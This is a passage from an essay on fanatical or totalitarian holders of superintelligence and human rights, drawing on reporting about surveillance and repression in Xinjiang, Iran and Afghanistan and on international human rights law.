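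Fanatics could also survive without dominating anyone else. In January 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 74% chance to an AI transformation that left several powers in place. Such a world might include a few theocracies that used AI to suppress dissent and had strong enough defenses to deter invasion. North Korea, with an economy of about $30 billion, has survived partly through repression and deterrence. Althaus and his co-authors warn that if humanity settles space, even 1% of it under fanatical rule could contain enormous suffering. They also caution against trying to remove all fanatics from power whatever the consequences, since that would risk war.

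Some critics would worry less about what powerful people believe than about nobody being able to resist them. Even a benevolent ruler's values may change, and a secular conqueror can be as deadly as a pious one. Althaus and his co-authors would answer that beliefs still affect how bad the outcome is. A conqueror who wants land may stop once he has it, while one who thinks God demands the punishment of unbelievers has a reason to continue after he has won. Both concerns mostly call for the same precautions, such as guarding model weights and preventing AI-enabled coups.

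Althaus and his co-authors would ideally screen senior staff at AI companies for fanatical traits, but they consider existing tests of dangerous personality traits almost useless and doubt that companies would adopt better ones. Screening would also be easy to abuse. A government could persecute a religion by declaring it fanatical, and an employer that rejected anyone with intense faith might turn away people whose conscience would make them refuse an unlawful order.

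## What would happen to human rights

Human rights law developed among states that need their people and have reason to fear one another. A dominant holder of superintelligence might not need its people or have reason to fear other states. It could still choose to respect everyone's rights, but few of the pressures that restrain governments today would apply to it.

### How the law works

In December 1948 the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a list of rights that belong to every person. The Declaration is not a treaty, so UN members followed it with two treaties that bind the states that ratify them. The *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) covers freedoms such as speech, worship and fair trial. The other covenant, on economic, social and cultural rights, covers work, food, health and education. Both took effect in 1976. Of the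 two countries most likely to produce a superintelligence, the United States has ratified only the first covenant and China only the second.

A state has to respect rights by not violating them, protect people from violations by others, and fulfil rights by taking action, such as building schools. A consensus on these three duties has emerged over the past two decades, according to the University of Michigan's history of human rights standards.

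In an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, a government may suspend some civil and political rights. It must proclaim the emergency officially, do no more than the situation strictly requires and notify other states immediately. No emergency justifies arbitrary killing, torture, slavery or violations of freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) adds that governments may never take hostages, hold people in secret or convict anyone without a proper court.

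Privacy, speech, assembly and voting have weaker protection because a government can lawfully restrict them temporarily in an emergency. The holder of a superintelligence could always cite an emergency, since someone else might build a second superintelligence. But the Committee says emergency measures must be temporary and aim above all to restore normal life. Suspending free speech permanently would therefore be illegal even if the danger were real.

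### Holders that the law barely reaches

Human rights treaties bind states, so a company's human rights duties come mostly from national law. LSE's *International Human Rights Law* explains that a state must protect people from businesses and act when a business infringes their rights. This works as long as the state is stronger than the business. A government that could not run its hospitals or army without one company's superintelligence would still have a duty to restrain that company, but might be unable to. Under the UN's 2011 principles on business and human rights, companies should respect rights everywhere, but the principles are not binding.

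Armed groups have an even narrower duty, which the Right to Education Initiative describes as a negative obligation to refrain from violations. If a sect came to govern a country, UN bodies would probably hold it to that country's treaties, as they do with the Taliban. The Universal Declaration leaves open who bears many of the duties, probably because governments would have resisted anything more explicit in 1947 and 1948, according to *Responsibility for Human Rights*. Lawyers could use that openness to argue that a company with the power of a state has a state's duties.

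International criminal law applies to individuals, so a chief executive or a guru can be guilty of crimes against humanity. But the International Criminal Court has no police force, and neither the United States nor China is a member.

Human rights would be hard to enforce against any dominant holder, including a government. According to the research service GSDRC, UN human rights bodies monitor, advise and hold dialogues with states. Stronger pressure comes from other states, through sanctions, lost trade or, rarely, military force. None of this would work against a holder that could defeat or outlast everyone else.

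Outside monitoring also depends on government funding. In January 2025 the United States froze its foreign aid, which eventually ended more than 80% of the programmes run by Freedom House, an American organisation that measures political freedom (Iyer and Hendrix, 2025, *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year*). Freedom House's internet survey covered 72 countries in 2025 and only 38 in 2026.

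### What analysts expect, and what is extrapolation

Few researchers have asked directly what a human holder of superintelligence would do to human rights. In *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Mathias Risse separates existing threats from the distant possibility of machines that are morally superior to people. Such machines would challenge the assumption behind human rights that human life ranks above other kinds. In *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights* (2019), Steven Livingston and Risse ask what superintelligent machines and humans would owe each other. That question matters much less if the machines carry out a dictator's decisions instead of making their own.

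UN bodies have concentrated on existing technology. In 2018 the Human Rights Committee said that states should not deploy autonomous weapons unless their use respects the right to life. In 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, called for a moratorium, until adequate safeguards exist, on AI systems that seriously threaten human rights. The RAND and CFG scenarios leave most of the consequences for rights unstated.

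Some human rights advocates think superintelligence already gets too much attention. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp object to calculations in which a small chance of a vast future harm outweighs any human rights violation happening now. They also suggest that these violations could lead to catastrophe by eroding democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against serious threats. This second argument gives people who worry about superintelligence a reason to defend rights today, which makes the two concerns more compatible than Müller and Spielkamp allow.

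In what follows, the accounts of Xinjiang, Iran and Afghanistan rest on documented evidence. The claims about what a superintelligence would add are extrapolation.

### Privacy and belief

Police in Xinjiang, in western China, use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to choose people to investigate. It combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officials' visits to homes. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) describes how a police app that feeds data into the system directed officers' attention to people who used unusually large amounts of electricity, avoided their neighbours or enthusiastically collected money for mosques.

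According to a leaked Chinese government bulletin, a surveillance platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them, almost two-thirds, to "education and training" centres. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the bulletin in 2019. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups may amount to crimes against humanity. China says the centres taught job skills and prevented terrorism.

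Iran uses similar technology to enforce religious dress. In April 2024 the authorities sent up drones in Tehran and southern Iran to look for women without headscarves, and they have installed facial recognition at the entrance to a Tehran university, according to Iran International. They also appear to use cameras on major roads, and the police offer a phone app called Nazer for reporting uncovered women in vehicles, according to the Irish Examiner's *Iran electronically scans women for headscarf violations, UN report warns*. Only police and vetted members of the public can file reports. *Iran turns to tech to crush dissent* reports that a September 2024 update extended the app to ambulances, taxis and public transport, and that police still confiscate women's cars. These findings come from the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which drew on interviews with 285 victims, witnesses and others.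 The mission needed only "reasonable grounds to believe" a claim, a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

A superintelligence could end privacy by watching everyone all the time, which would remove the leniency that is possible when surveillance depends on people. China's rulers use cameras, phones and informers to watch for religious devotion in Xinjiang, which they treat as a warning sign. Iran's clerics use the same methods to enforce devotion. Both governments need a great many people to do this, and in Iran a woman may escape punishment because the driver behind her doesn't care what she wears and so doesn't report her.

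A superintelligence might work out beliefs that people had never revealed, from what they read, whom they avoided and how they reacted to a sermon or a speech. Human rights law lets governments limit some religious practices, for example to protect public safety, but not belief itself. Governments have given up little by accepting this rule, because they could not read minds. A ruler who could detect disbelief would be much more tempted to punish it.

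Some of the necessary infrastructure is appearing for other reasons. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) reports that by June 2026, 10 of the 38 countries in Freedom House's survey had proposed, passed or implemented age checks for social media or other non-pornographic content. These laws aim to protect children. But a bill that Turkey's parliament passed in April would run the checks through a government identity portal, which would link every account to a real name in a country that regularly jails people for what they post.

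### Expression, assembly and political participation

Iran also shows how a government silences people when it can't control what they say. Protests over the economy began in late December 2025 and spread to all 31 provinces. The government shut down almost all internet access for 20 days in January, then cut off most of the population again for about 88 days after the United States and Israel attacked in February, according to Vesteinsson. The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026) reports that the UN mission counts a single blackout of more than five months. The two counts probably treat periods of partial access differently. By May, Iranians could buy an "Internet Pro" package at five times the normal price if they agreed to surveillance.

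Shutting down the internet to silence critics is expensive because it also stops shops and banks from working. An AI censor that understood every message could remove only criticism and let business continue, so a ruler could afford to censor permanently.

Freedom House warned in 2023 that AI was making censorship and surveillance faster, cheaper and more effective (Taipei Times, 2023). Its 2026 survey found that internet freedom had fallen for the sixteenth year in a row, worsening in 16 countries and improving in 8. But the worst abuses it describes involve familiar methods such as shutdowns and arrests, and its new evidence about AI mostly concerns governments misusing laws meant to control AI. In the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí, for example, the authorities used a law against AI disinformation to detain two journalists who had reported on a video accusing the governor of corruption.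 The governor said the video was AI-generated. Governments have apparently not yet used much of what AI could do.

A dominant holder could end freedom of assembly by identifying the organisers of a protest from their messages and arresting them the day before. Facial recognition already seems to discourage protest in China, according to the "AI-tocracy" study. The holder could let elections continue on matters like schools and roads, but not on who commands the superintelligence. It could also bar inconvenient candidates or persuade each voter using what it knew about them.

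Superintelligence would arrive in a world that is already becoming less free. In 2025, political rights and civil liberties got worse in 54 countries and better in 35, according to Freedom House's *After 20 Years of Global Decline* (2026). Only 21% of people now live in countries that Freedom House rates as Free, down from 46% two decades ago. Most of that fall comes from India's downgrade to Partly Free in 2021, so the percentage exaggerates how widespread the change has been. However, the decline has lasted twenty years, and media freedom, personal expression and due process have suffered most.

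### Fair trial, torture and life

The UN mission concluded in September 2026 that Iran's suppression of the protests involved crimes against humanity, including murder and torture. Security forces fired rifles into crowds from rooftops and shot people from behind as they fled. More than 700 people went to a single Tehran hospital with eye injuries in three days, according to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN: Iranian Authorities Committed Crimes Against Humanity* (2026). The mission could not establish the death toll, but had strong grounds to believe it was significantly higher than the official figure. A human rights organisation collected the names of 221 children who were killed. Vesteinsson writes of thousands of deaths, with some estimates reaching 30,000.

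Human soldiers can refuse to shoot, but they often don't. Some of South Korea's officers refused to help with martial law, while the men on the rooftops in Iran obeyed their orders. Obedient autonomous weapons would never refuse, and they would also leave fewer witnesses. The mission that investigated the shootings in Iran interviewed 73 people and studied medical records and videos. It would have had far less evidence if machines had done the shooting, run the hospitals and deleted the videos.

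Iran executed at least 29 men between March and August 2026 after rushed trials connected to protests, according to The National. By March 2025 it had executed 10 men over the protests of 2022, amid concerns that some confessions were obtained through torture, according to UN Geneva's *HRC Press Conference* (2025). A dominant holder could end fair trials more quietly. It could detain people for what a system predicts they will do, as in Xinjiang, or replace judges with an AI that it commands. Such an AI might judge evidence better than any human, but a defendant could appeal only to another court that the holder controlled.

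Superintelligence might make one abuse, torture, less common in some circumstances. Interrogators often torture people for information, and a holder who already knew everything would not need to. But torture is also used to punish and to frighten others. Human guards sometimes refuse to take part, leak a photograph or call a doctor, and a holder could remove that protection by using machine guards that never did. If the holder also believed that God wanted wrongdoers to suffer, as a minority in the survey on eternal punishment apparently did, there would be no practical limit on how long the suffering lasted.

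A democratic government can also violate the right to life, particularly abroad. The mission had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed war crimes in two air strikes on Iran in 2026. One hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. The United States has not admitted responsibility but says it is investigating, and members of Congress have pressed for answers. Iranians cannot vote in American elections, and people outside a dominant democracy would be in the same position.

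### Livelihood, and how the two orders would differ

The Taliban have taken away many women's livelihoods with very little technology. In December 2022 they closed universities to women and banned them from working for aid organisations. By August 2024 the Taliban's bans had deprived at least 1.4 million girls of access to secondary school, according to UNESCO. In July 2025 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for the Taliban's leader and chief justice for persecuting women and girls, but both men remain free. Some women still teach secretly at home or study online. A superintelligence that approved every payment, job and internet connection could end a person's livelihood completely by refusing all three.

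Death tolls are a poor measure of the harm a permanent tyranny would do. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes "only" a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades to North Korea's regime, but nearly half of the country's 26 million people are malnourished, and South Koreans are more than 20 times richer.

The table extrapolates from past and present regimes to show how a totalitarian order with a secular ideology might differ from a theocratic one.

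| Right | Secular totalitarian order | Theocratic order |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The state searches for disloyalty | The state searches for sin, especially in family and sexual life |
| Expression | Criticism of the leader or ideology is a crime | Blasphemy is a crime, though scholars may debate doctrine |
| Religion and belief | Every faith must submit to the ideology | One faith has privileges, while converts and minorities suffer most |
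| Assembly | Rallies are compulsory and independent groups illegal | Approved worship is free or compulsory, other worship risky |
| Political participation | One party chooses the candidates | Clerics choose the candidates or rule by decree |
| Fair trial | Loyalty can matter more than evidence | Religious law decides, and may give women and unbelievers fewer rights |
| Livelihood | Jobs and food depend on loyalty | Jobs and schooling depend on sex and faith |
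| Freedom from torture | Torture produces confessions and fear | Painful punishment may also be a religious duty |
| Life | The state kills supposed enemies of the people | The state also kills for apostasy or blasphemy |

The two orders would usually put different people most at risk. Under Stalin, loyal officials were often in great danger because he saw them as rivals. In a theocracy, women, converts and religious minorities can expect to lose rights even if they never oppose anyone. The UN fact-finding mission reported in March 2026 that Iran systematically discriminates against Bahá'ís, a religious minority, according to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN Fact-Finding Mission Warns Iran’s Human Rights Crisis Could Worsen* (2026).

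### When rulers no longer need people

Many people won their rights because rulers needed their work. In 1978 striking oil workers deprived Iran's shah of much of his income and helped bring him down. In 1980 Polish shipyard workers went on strike and won the first independent trade union in the communist bloc. Neither government could easily replace the strikers. Grey and Segerie warn that automation could make people economically irrelevant, and robot soldiers could make them militarily irrelevant too.

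Suppose a ruler values unchecked power as much as 5% of the state's income, and repression would reduce what people contribute to that income by 20%. If people produce all of the income, repression costs the ruler 20% of it and isn't worth it. If machines produce 95%, repression costs only 1% (20% of the remaining 5%), and the ruler gains by it. People lose bargaining power because they produce a smaller share of the income, even though they might be just as productive as before, and even richer.

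Recent improvements in freedom also depended on people's power to remove their rulers. Freedom House's 2026 internet survey highlights progress in two countries, Bangladesh and the Gambia, both of which had removed repressive leaders. In Bangladesh, a mass uprising drove out Sheikh Hasina in August 2024, after the army became unwilling to keep suppressing it. The country then had its first year without an internet shutdown since 2016. But the new authorities banned her party from the next election, and more than 280 journalists faced politicised charges. An uprising therefore offers only a chance of freedom, and machine soldiers could remove that chance by continuing to suppress protesters when human soldiers would refuse.

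One objection is that many countries already protect people who have nothing to bargain with, such as babies and people with severe disabilities. They clearly do so partly out of moral concern, but relatives, neighbours and other voters can also put pressure on governments to protect these people. If only the holder of the superintelligence had power, everyone else would depend on the holder's goodwill as babies depend on their parents.

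Norway is a counterexample. Oil has made its government less dependent on taxing ordinary work, yet it is one of the freest countries in the world, largely because it was a stable democracy before it found the oil. This suggests that citizens may be able to keep the right to dismiss whoever commands the machines if they still have it when machines take over most work. Winning that right later would be much harder.

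Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who give tasks to AI do not permanently lose power as long as they can still change the arrangement or replace the system. They also note that people could lose their influence for good while remaining alive and prosperous, and might not notice the loss until they disagreed with whoever held power about something important.

### Whether a superintelligence could protect rights better than states

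States are supposed to be the main protectors of human rights, but *States*, a guide from the Geneva-based human rights organisation ISHR, acknowledges that they have also committed some of history's worst atrocities. Iran ratified the covenant on civil and political rights in 1975, yet the UN mission could not prevent the executions it described. A superintelligence could watch every prison for signs of torture, give every defendant an excellent lawyer and refuse to help anyone commit a massacre. It could also make economic and social rights much easier to fulfil. The covenant on these rights only requires governments to work towards them as far as their resources allow, and a superintelligence might make food and medicine so cheap that no government could claim it was unable to afford them.

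MacAskill and Moorhouse, quoted by Müller and Spielkamp, say that some problems will arise before an aligned superintelligence can help, although they call it "tempting" to rely on one to solve other problems. One such early problem would be the first holder seizing power. That would determine who gave instructions to the superintelligence that was supposed to protect human rights.

Suppose the first person to control a superintelligence is kind. He abolishes torture and hunger, and lets newspapers print what they like. Twenty years later, he closes one for embarrassing his family. Its readers can ask him to reconsider, but if he refuses, they have no one else to ask. It is unclear whether they ever had a right to a free press if he could end it at will.

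The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined something similar in *The Nature and Value of Rights* (1970). People in his invented town of Nowheresville treat one another well, but nobody has the idea of claiming anything as their due. He argued that they lack something important, because being able to make claims is part of respecting oneself and others. The kind ruler's subjects do have the idea, but they can't make him honor their claims.

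The preamble to the covenant on civil and political rights says that rights "derive from the inherent dignity of the human person". On this view, people would keep their moral rights under any ruler. He could violate press freedom but could not take it away, because he never granted it. The covenant also requires an effective remedy for violations, and the UN Human Rights Committee says this duty continues even in an emergency. The readers could have a remedy only if somebody could overrule the ruler. If nobody could, they had a moral right and twenty years of good treatment, but no effective legal protection.

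A prisoner facing torture might reasonably prefer a kind dictator to an unenforced treaty, because being treated well matters more than whether philosophers would call that treatment a right. But the prisoner also needs the good treatment to continue, and the dictator could change his mind or die.

It would be better if the superintelligence enforced people's rights even against the ruler who controlled it. If a court ordered that a newspaper the ruler had closed be allowed to reopen, the system would obey the court. People could then challenge the ruler, so their rights would exist in law as well as in practice. Developers would have to build the court's authority into the system before anyone became dominant, because a ruler would have little reason to add it afterwards.

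Even if a superintelligence enforced human rights, someone would still have to decide what those rights mean. The 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does not mention sexual orientation. In *Toonen v. Australia* (1994), the Human Rights Committee interpreted the covenant's ban on sex discrimination to include it, and found that Tasmania's laws against gay sex violated the right to privacy. A superintelligence that enforced the covenant as it was understood in 1966 would have prevented that change, while one that developed its own interpretation would be making law for everyone. Human courts could keep the final decision, provided that whoever controlled the superintelligence could not choose all the judges.

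AI could do much of the useful work without such authority. It could read every custody record, alert a judge to signs of torture and help a prisoner write a complaint. Governments could start testing this with the AI systems they already have. A government that refuses to let an AI monitor its prisons today is unlikely to give a superintelligence the power to release prisoners.
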